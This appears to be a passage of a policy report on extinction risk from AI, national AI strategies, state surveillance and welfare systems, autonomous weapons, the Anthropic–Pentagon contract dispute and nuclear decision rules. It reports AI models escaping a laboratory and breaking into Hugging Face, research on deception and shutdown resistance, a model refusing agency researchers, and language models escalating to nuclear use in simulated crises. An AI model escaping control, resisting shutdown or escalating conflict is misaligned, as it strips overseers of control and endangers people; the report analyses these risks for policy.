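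These statements are good evidence that some people close to the work are afraid, but weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Coxon reported what colleagues believe could happen, not how likely it is, and Hubinger's posts contain no calculation that anyone could check. A simple financial motive looks unlikely in Coxon's case, since Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left before any of his shares vested. Coxon also told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what competitive pressure would do later.

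President Trump rejected the warnings within days. When asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any", and said his concern was losing to China (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He told another reporter that there would always be something to stop the machines: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." On 14 September, the day TC260 published its third framework, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* also quotes him as saying that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president.

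Not everyone in his administration agrees. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times for *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most concerned, though "most of the administration is accelerationist". Congress had already passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess existential risks, including those from emerging technologies. The act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The research organisation RAND covered AI in the assessment it produced for the department in 2024.

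| Text | Wording | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|
| China's Framework 3.0 | Prompt measures against risks to human survival; AI always under human control | Nobody directly, though regulators can measure companies against it |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control is a systemic risk | Companies that sign must assess it and decide whether it is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | A model that evades control is one route to catastrophic risk | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework |
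| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Existential risk means possible human extinction | The Department of Homeland Security must assess it |
| Bletchley Declaration | Potential for catastrophic harm | Nobody |

Only the last two of these duties and texts are addressed to governments, and one of those two is not binding. California and the EU leave most of the planning to the companies.

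### Should a state plan for extinction caused by AI?

The case for planning has four premises:

1. Developers may soon build AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.
2. People may fail to keep such systems under control.
3. If that failure led to extinction, nobody could put it right afterwards.
4. Planning by governments can make it less likely.

None of the uncertain premises has to be probable for the argument to work. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that developers build such systems within ten years, a one-in-five chance that people then lose control of them, and a one-in-ten chance that this kills everyone. Together, these give a 1% chance that everyone dies. If planning removed a tenth of that risk, it would save eight million lives on average, which is 0.1% of eight billion. Hubinger's estimate of the risk is more than ten times higher, while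 a sceptic might choose a figure a thousand times lower than 1%. The expected benefit would then be 8,000 lives, which many ordinary safety programmes could match.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* distinguishes two kinds of doubt about the first premise. One is that AI is mostly hype, a view that is very hard to maintain after the events of 2026. The other is that AI is a powerful but "normal" technology, which firms, armies and bureaucracies will take decades to absorb while people remain in charge. This view is easier to defend because it is compatible with very capable models. But slow adoption offers little protection against a system that escapes from a laboratory, as OpenAI's models did in July. TC260 and Hubinger, who have little in common politically, both see AI beginning to speed up its own development, which could also shorten the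 time available.

The objection to the second premise is that it lacks evidence. Lianhe Zaobao's article argues that one break-in is a long way from a system that can hold resources and resist human intervention for years. That seems right, because the danger depends on a system's abilities, its tendency to act against people's wishes, and the access it has. The events of July showed some of each, but not enough of any to threaten humanity. According to *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, by the AI researcher Goertzel, Anthropic's reply is that rare faults could compound as models build their successors, in updates that people understand less and less. Goertzel considers this reasoning shallow, and nobody has observed the whole process.

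Still, the missing evidence may arrive too late. Regulators can observe deception, escape and resistance to shutdown separately, and researchers have reported all three. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind about a risk, and whether they expect it to arrive before the chance to act has passed. Proof of a permanent loss of control would come too late for governments to prevent it. A sceptic could reasonably wait to see a model evade competent monitoring for months, provided that someone is checking for this.

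Few people dispute that extinction is irreversible. The objection to the third premise is that once officials count the loss as vast, even a tiny and poorly supported probability can draw attention away from fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs, which are already harming people. Attention is limited, so this is a real problem, but it is smaller than it looks when the same measure addresses both extinction and present harms. Monitoring agents, reporting incidents and keeping the ability to switch systems off all help with ordinary accidents too, and China's framework covers labour disruption and loss of control in one document. The conflict is sharp when a precaution is expensive and useful only against extinction, and in that case the weak evidence should count heavily against the precaution.

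A political objection to the fourth premise is that planning may mainly benefit whoever is ahead. Rules that are expensive to follow can protect large companies from small ones, and a slowdown could preserve the leading country's advantage. Chinese state media make the argument about countries. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, *China Daily* described their calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. *Global Times* called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the foreign ministry spoke of fearmongering. The suspicion has some basis. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China and want the United States to keep its lead, while also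 asking China to cooperate on safety. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) concludes that Beijing wants an equal role in setting standards.

Trump makes the reverse accusation, that restraint would let China win the race, so each government says the same warnings benefit the other.

A warning can be true even if someone profits from it, and these warnings do not come only from American companies. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), including the prominent Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, warned of an irreversible loss of human control. *Global Times* itself argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which assumes the risk exists. The day after the fearmongering remark, the same foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting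 out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

The charge of self-interest is therefore much stronger against particular remedies than against planning in general. Trump's adviser David Sacks objects that the United States could never verify a Chinese promise to hold back. If he is right, that is a serious problem for an agreement to slow down, but not for preparing at home. Gruetzemacher recommends investing now to reduce the number of systems an escaped AI could attack, because in the worst cases nobody could regain control afterwards. A government could do that without trusting its rivals, and it would help no matter which country the AI came from.

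## What governments want AI for

National strategies name four main purposes for AI, and most governments pursue all of them in very different proportions.

A government that wants a lead over rivals judges its progress against theirs, so it fails if its own models improve enormously but a rival's improve more. Another aim is economic growth through wide use of AI, which doesn't require a lead because a factory gains from good software whether or not foreign factories have it too. Technological sovereignty means that a country can keep its AI running without the permission of foreign suppliers or their governments, and adequate models may be enough for that. Governments also want AI to improve public services, for example by shortening hospital queues or speeding up benefit payments, and the people who use these services mostly don't care who made the model.

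Suppose a hospital in Lyon pays an American company for a model that reads scans. Patients get faster diagnoses and the hospital saves money, so France does well on services and growth. But France also depends more on a foreign supplier, and the revenue strengthens the United States, which is already ahead in AI. The French government could insist on a European model to protect its sovereignty, but if that model is worse, patients will get worse care.

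### Strategies and money

The United States' first priority is to lead in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes a race for "global dominance" and has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The plan's reasoning, included in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated copy by the think tank CNAS, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan leaves most of the building to private companies. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, a comparison by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan and finds that the administration concentrates on removing bureaucratic barriers.

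The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science, gives the state a much larger role. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists commitments that more than 15 agencies made in July. The Energy Department has built a platform that connects researchers with data, computing and AI tools, and it has chosen 278 projects. Agencies will use the platform to look for the causes of chronic disease, plan the electricity grid and design new materials, among other things. The stated goal is to double the country's research output.

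Much of the money for Genesis isn't new. IFP, a Washington think tank, traces most of the Energy Department's early Genesis awards and offers, which total about $614 million, to the department's ordinary annual budget. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.2 billion for an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which had no funding line in the previous two years. But FedScoop reported that the department's Office of Science, which also supports the mission, would receive $7.1 billion, 13% less than in 2026. The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, plans to contribute more than $1.5 billion over two years, according to Skinner, who writes for the research-policy group SSTI.

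China's government puts more weight on wide use. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, set out the AI Plus programme in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The programme covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Officials want AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include AI-enabled phones, computers and cars, so ordinary upgrades could account for much of the progress towards these targets.

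AI Plus also has a prominent place in China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The government wants "core digital economy industries" to produce 12.5% of GDP, up from just over 10.5%, according to a Reuters report carried by National Record. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) describes technological dominance as one of the plan's core national security goals, and Chorzempa finds that the Chinese and American plans are both preoccupied with strategic competition.

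Neither document sets a single budget for AI Plus. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites a forecast that China's AI investment would reach $98 billion in 2025, compared with $110 billion of private investment in the United States. The two figures are not directly comparable because the American one excludes public money.

The EU's largest computing programme is mainly about sovereignty. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, the bloc relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The European Commission's response is to support seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running models. The *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, requires each gigafactory to have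 at least three to four times as many of the most advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful existing "AI factories", which are smaller public computing centres.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories have a headline budget of about €30 billion, but officials still hope to attract most of it. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that up to €10 billion would come from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, found only about €1 billion committed. Another €4 billion of promised EU money depends on a budget for 2028 to 2034 that politicians have not yet agreed, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*.

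Construction of the EU's AI gigafactories hasn't started. The EU once expected to choose the sites by the end of 2025, but bids for the larger ones are now due on 30 December 2026 and for the medium-sized ones on 4 February 2027. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen recalls expecting four or five proposals and receiving 77. She called what was then the latest delay "very regrettable" and said that member states had asked for time to arrange financing and contracts. Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* relays a newspaper report that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have since left a German bidding group. Fakti's industry sources doubt that enough European firms want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also object to a requirement to split capacity equally between training and use, because they estimate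 that 70% of demand is for use.

If the EU builds all seven gigafactories, European firms could stop depending on American data-centre owners, but they will still depend on American chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply hardware. It expects steady demand from the sites to encourage European chip design and, eventually, manufacturing. That may work, but more likely in the 2030s than in the next few years.

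The €30 billion is also modest in scale. *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* (Shelton, 2026) converts it to $34 billion. That is about 6% of the $527 billion that industry analysts quoted by Chatham House expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026 alone. Von der Leyen puts the investment needed for sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* (The Brussels Times). That estimate covers chips, computing and advanced models, according to *Costa* (Report.az, 2026).

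India, the Gulf states and Britain each have a different mix of aims for AI. India puts growth and public services ahead of outcompeting other countries. In March 2024 its cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The Takshashila Institution describes a programme of subsidised computing and applications in many languages, which should help a state that lacks the staff to deliver its services.

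The Gulf states have plenty of capital and energy but few frontier developers. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain. Both countries hope AI will provide income after oil. Their investments are giving them influence over the supply of computing power, but they depend on advanced chips from American companies, which need US government approval to export them.

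In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, the British government promised to expand its computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Chatham House observes that the Labour government had pledged to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment. This helps growth but creates a problem for sovereignty, which the government has tried to address with a separate fund of up to £500 million for British AI.

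### The state as builder, buyer and regulator

A state can build AI with its own staff, data and computers, buy it ready-made or commission it to its specification, and regulate what others build and sell. Most governments do all three, often in the same programme.

Genesis is the clearest case of a state building AI itself, because government laboratories provide the data, the supercomputers and many of the researchers, though 24 outside organisations have signed agreements to collaborate. In the EU's gigafactory programme, the state is mainly a buyer. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), private groups will build and run the sites, and the EU and 18 member states will jointly pay for computing time. The public money guarantees some demand, while investors carry the risk that there will be no other customers.

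China's government takes a more active role than Washington in directing chips, data and computing, but its companies do most of the AI work. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's translation, encourages public bodies to buy computing services and lease computing power. Ben Murphy, a DigiChina contributor, points out that the plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes and partners on state-funded projects, because officials worry that discoveries in public laboratories don't reach the market. Chatham House's reference to China's "state-directed AI labs" is too simple on the evidence of the plan.

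Governments can also regulate AI through what they buy. Trump's order on "woke AI" directs federal agencies to favour models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. No company has to sell to the government, but a developer that wants the contract may well change the model for all its customers. The EU's strategy for AI adoption likewise favours European suppliers in public purchasing.

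The next table gives one civil system for each jurisdiction and shows how its government obtained it.

| Jurisdiction | System | Use | How the government obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ImmigrationOS | Helps immigration officers select people for deportation and track departures | Commissioned from Palantir in 2025 for about $30 million |
| China | Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Combines surveillance data and flags people for police to investigate | Commissioned from a state-owned defence group |
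| EU (Netherlands) | SyRI | Linked personal records to flag possible benefit fraud | Government system; a court stopped it in 2020 |
| United Kingdom | Model for Universal Credit advances | Flags benefit claims for fraud checks | The welfare department's own model |
| India | Bhashini | Translates public services between Indian languages | Government programme working with universities |
| United Arab Emirates | TAMM, Abu Dhabi | One app for government services, with an AI assistant | Government app that uses Microsoft's AI services |

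These examples can't be turned into national percentages. Official inventories, where they exist, usually count projects, so a small chatbot counts as much as a national police system. Many systems are also hybrids, in which civil servants write software around a model a company trained. Where the model comes from matters a good deal for sovereignty. American agencies can buy frontier models from domestic companies, and Chinese local governments can run domestic open-weight models on their own machines, as Shenzhen's Futian district did with DeepSeek in early 2025. British and most European agencies that want the best models have to rent them from abroad.

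### Welfare, policing and control of information

Governments usually introduce AI in welfare to save money and direct help to the right people, but its mistakes affect people who may have no savings and little idea how to appeal. The Dutch system SyRI searched for fraud by combining work, debt, housing and other records, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because people couldn't find out how the system assessed them. In Britain, an internal welfare department analysis obtained by The Guardian in 2024 found that the department's fraud model selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that officials, not the model, make the final decision. Human review is a safeguard, but a weaker one if officials mostly see cases the model has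 selected.

Health programmes have a better balance of benefit and danger because the state is offering people something rather than looking for a reason to refuse them, though an error can still harm a patient. Under Genesis, the US Department of Veterans Affairs will combine its health records with genetic data from the Million Veteran Program and train models to detect disease earlier. The EU has a similar initiative for cancer images.

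In policing, the same ability to combine records gives the state much more power over individuals. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the Xinjiang platform's police app in 2019 and found that it flagged lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. The State Council's AI Plus document extends AI to public security warnings and management nationwide, which it presents as ordinary safety work alongside disaster relief and workplace inspections. ImmigrationOS operates under a different legal system, where courts can rule against the government, but it also helps officials find people they want to remove.

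China is also open about using AI to control information. The State Council calls for AI that can precisely identify information online, assess situations early and handle risks in real time. Mei Danowski, another DigiChina contributor, connects the five-year plan with long-running campaigns against misinformation, online abuse and other content that regulators disapprove of. The American order on "woke AI" is much narrower, since it applies only to what federal agencies buy. But both governments treat the views expressed in a model's output as a proper concern of the state. Critics cited by the Takshashila Institution fear that the American order could politicize safety assessments.

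### Does purpose decide which dangers a government sees?

A government would naturally notice dangers to its own plans, and for a state seeking a lead in AI, the obvious danger is losing the race. Chatham House describes very advanced AI as a prize that rival powers also see as an existential risk if someone else wins it. Consistent with this, Trump replied to September's extinction warnings by saying his concern was losing to China.

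A state seeking social stability is likely to worry more about unemployment, rumours and disorder. China's State Council, for example, tells officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to steer resources towards work that creates jobs. The country's five-year plan promises action against deepfakes, data abuse and privacy breaches. For a state seeking independence, reliance on foreigners is itself a danger, and the European Commission makes this argument for building AI gigafactories.

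The official lists of dangers overlap much more than this account predicts. China's standards committee TC260 and the drafters of the EU's code both include loss of control, although China prizes stability and the EU wants independence. The Trump administration has kept the Energy Department's ability to test models for nuclear and biological dangers, according to the Takshashila Institution. One of the Genesis challenges is to detect biological threats early and trace their source. All three governments also worry about cyberattacks. A pathogen or a broken power grid would ruin any of their plans, so it makes sense that their goals for AI hardly affect whether such dangers appear on their lists.

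Comparing countries is a weak test of whether a government's goals for AI shape its approach to risk, because countries differ in so many other ways. China wants self-sufficiency in chips as well as stability, and the United States wants economic growth as well as a lead in AI. The influence could also run the other way, since officials who already think AI is fairly safe will find a race more attractive.

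A change within one country is more informative, because the technology and most of the institutions stay the same. When Trump replaced Biden, the purpose of US policy moved sharply towards dominance. The new administration dropped federal work on algorithmic discrimination and civil rights, began removing references to fairness and bias from its main risk-management guidance, and ended a requirement for developers to disclose the training of very large models. It kept the work on nuclear and biological dangers. Party politics explains part of this, but the pattern suggests that a government's aims affect its view of social harms more than its view of weapons. Britain similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, as the government turned towards growth, and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

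Governments differ most over whether the state itself can be a source of danger from AI. European law treats many uses of AI in welfare and policing as high-risk and prohibits some outright. The United States still requires federal agencies to manage the risks of their own high-risk systems, though it has weakened other protections. Chinese planners promise to introduce AI into government prudently, but in AI Plus they treat police monitoring and control of online information as ways to reduce risk, since a government that values stability above all has little reason to see its own surveillance as a threat.

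What a government wants AI for also affects how much it will give up to reduce a danger it has recognised. On 4 September 2026 von der Leyen met senior officials outside Brussels, where her industrial AI envoy described the economic opportunities and others raised the growing risks. The Indian Express reports that the Commission was left asking whether stricter rules would do economic and geopolitical damage if other countries didn't follow. The officials had not reached a conclusion by the end of the month.

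## Military use and human control of weapons

Armed forces want AI partly for its speed, which human review reduces. A force that expects its enemy to skip the review has a reason to skip it too. Most governments still say that people must stay responsible for the use of force, but they word this requirement differently, and the differences affect which weapons are allowed.

### What human control means

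A person controls a weapon fully if they decide when, where and against what it uses force, understand what it is likely to do, and can stop it. Few weapons always allow all of this. For example, a soldier often can't call back a guided missile after firing it. So governments argue about how much control is enough and when someone must exercise it.

Militaries describe human control of a weapon by the person's place in "the loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the American usage. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, and the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with no further intervention.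 Lethal autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition.

Many campaigners and some governments want "meaningful human control", by which they generally mean that a person has enough information and time to judge an attack, and a real ability to refuse it. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's defence ministry uses the phrase but says such control comes "through context-appropriate human involvement". This wording makes the standard more flexible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes more concrete rules. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on any that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

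The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government says the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise this judgement when deciding to launch a weapon, without controlling it afterwards. US policy doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in an urgent military need.

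In June 2026 President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update of the directive within 90 days. That month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would put the "appropriate levels" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

China would ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* lists the five traits that China gave in 2022: the weapon is lethal, nobody can intervene while it operates, nobody can terminate it, it kills indiscriminately, and it evolves beyond control. The institute interprets this to mean that a weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable, and that any other autonomous weapon needs only "appropriate" human involvement. Such a ban would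 restrict China very little, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons and an army seems to have little reason to want a weapon it could never turn off.

### A missile-defence system, a drone and targeting software

An anti-ship missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers 25 kilometres in about 37 seconds. If dozens arrive together, a crew can't approve each shot, so the ship's defences may have to select and fire at them automatically. The American directive exempts such systems from senior review if an operator supervises them, they target objects rather than people, and they protect a staffed site or crewed vessel. They would also meet most definitions of meaningful human control, because the area is small, the targets are distinctive and the operator can switch the system off. China's definition of autonomous weapons doesn't cover them. Supervision under such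 time pressure can still fail. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The standards differ on drones that select their own targets. Suppose a commander sends one to search a square kilometre for tanks for 20 minutes, where the enemy is jamming radio signals. Under US policy, this is an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon can use once senior officials approve it, and the commander exercises judgement by choosing the area, time and type of target. Supporters of meaningful human control would ask whether the commander knew how often the drone mistakes buses for tanks and whether civilians were nearby. If the drone instead spent a day hunting people in a town, nobody could foresee whom it would attack, and the ICRC's proposed ban would apply. China's proposed ban probably would not apply if the drone could distinguish soldiers from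 civilians or did not change its own behaviour.

The hardest case is software that proposes targets for people to approve. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and the United States hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If software proposed 1,000 targets evenly over 24 hours, ten people dividing the reviews would have about 14 minutes per target. That may be enough to check a tank in a desert, but probably not a block of flats.

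Under the American categories, a missile fired at one of these targets is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, however briefly they looked. The directive applies only to weapons, so it may not cover the software itself. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. China's definition wouldn't apply, since a person can intervene. Only the standard of meaningful human control addresses cursory review, and only if its supporters specify how much time and information a reviewer needs.

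The directive also excludes autonomous cyber operations, so it would not cover AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July, even if a military unit ran them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set limits through its contract, separate from the Pentagon's own directive. According to the company's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, then demanded it for "all lawful uses" that September. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

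Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the following events from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation stopped defence contractors from using the company's technology in their work for the Pentagon.

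The Pentagon argues that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. There is also a democratic argument that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out.

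Anthropic argues that the law targets hostile actors, that the Pentagon denied it the required notice and chance to respond, and that the designation was retaliation for its speech about AI safety. Amodei had said in February that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's evidence partly supports him, because a model whose refusals are hard to predict would be unreliable in a weapon.

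Two courts reached different results because Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, 2-1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority didn't require hostile intent. The majority held that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. It also found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy. It treated the missing notice as a harmless error. Judge Henderson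 dissented because she thought this law required malicious intent too.

The California ruling still blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under the law that the appeals court considered. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

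Even if Anthropic wins, other suppliers will find it harder to set such limits. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict a military AI system, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Many observers see this rule, discussed by Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, as a response to the dispute. Limits on autonomous weapons would then depend mainly on Congress and on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

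### From military AI to a larger catastrophe

Military AI could do far more damage by speeding up a conflict between major powers than through a drone that kills the wrong people, terrible as that would be. Suppose two navies let software respond to attacks within seconds. One system mistakes a radar fault for a launch and fires. The other detects a real attack and fires back, and the two exchange several more rounds before any political leader hears about it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten response times and make failures harder to correct.

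*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tested how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each round they could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

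These results are a good reason not to let such models make decisions in a crisis, but they don't measure how likely a war is. There were only a few games, the scenarios were about nuclear confrontation from the start, and nothing indicated to the models that real people would die. No government is known to have given a language model authority over nuclear weapons. The more realistic worry is that a hurried official will follow a model's advice.

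A wrong warning could cause a nuclear war even if a person makes the final decision. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99.9% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.999 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ (0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1%

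So about 99% of alarms would be false, even with a very accurate system. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. AI could reduce false alarms by comparing data from more sensors. But if officers came to trust it because it was nearly always right, they might be less willing to doubt it when it was wrong.

An arms race could also lead armed forces to use poorly tested systems. American officials have said that they may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo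 had set near-term deadlines for establishing it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a weapon changed by machine learning must be tested again, which is difficult when developers release new models every few months. In his memorandum, Trump asks for the most advanced models "without delay" but also orders new testing methods. The evidence that armed forces are speeding up is much stronger than the evidence that they are skipping tests, and they have their own reasons to test, since a faulty weapon can kill the soldiers using it.

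Whether military AI threatens humanity's survival depends mostly on nuclear weapons. Conventional autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe, but military AI could most directly cause something worse through a large nuclear war. Researchers disagree about whether even that would cause extinction.

### Nuclear decisions and the search for international rules

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such understanding between the two countries. It is a political statement with no means of verification, and it covers the decision to launch but not the warnings or advice that inform it. It is still useful because both governments can keep the promise without giving up any weapon they are known to have.

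At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, American diplomats in Geneva said the two leaders had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week, though the United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

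The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, have sought voluntary principles. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the 2024 blueprint in Seoul. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign, which limits the value of a voluntary text because they are the two leading countries in AI.

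Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In March 2026 the draft under discussion called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). This wording combined "judgment", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners prefer. Russia and the United States argued that existing law was sufficient.

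The United States and Russia weakened the draft in September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that they forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. That requirement would have directly addressed the targeting-software case. The Cypriot newspaper Politis adds that the text also lost references to predictability, reliability and traceability. The draft still recognised that human judgement and control are needed to comply with the law of war.

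At the treaty's review conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that at about 2:00 on the final night, the draft would have had countries "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans had looked for a compromise.

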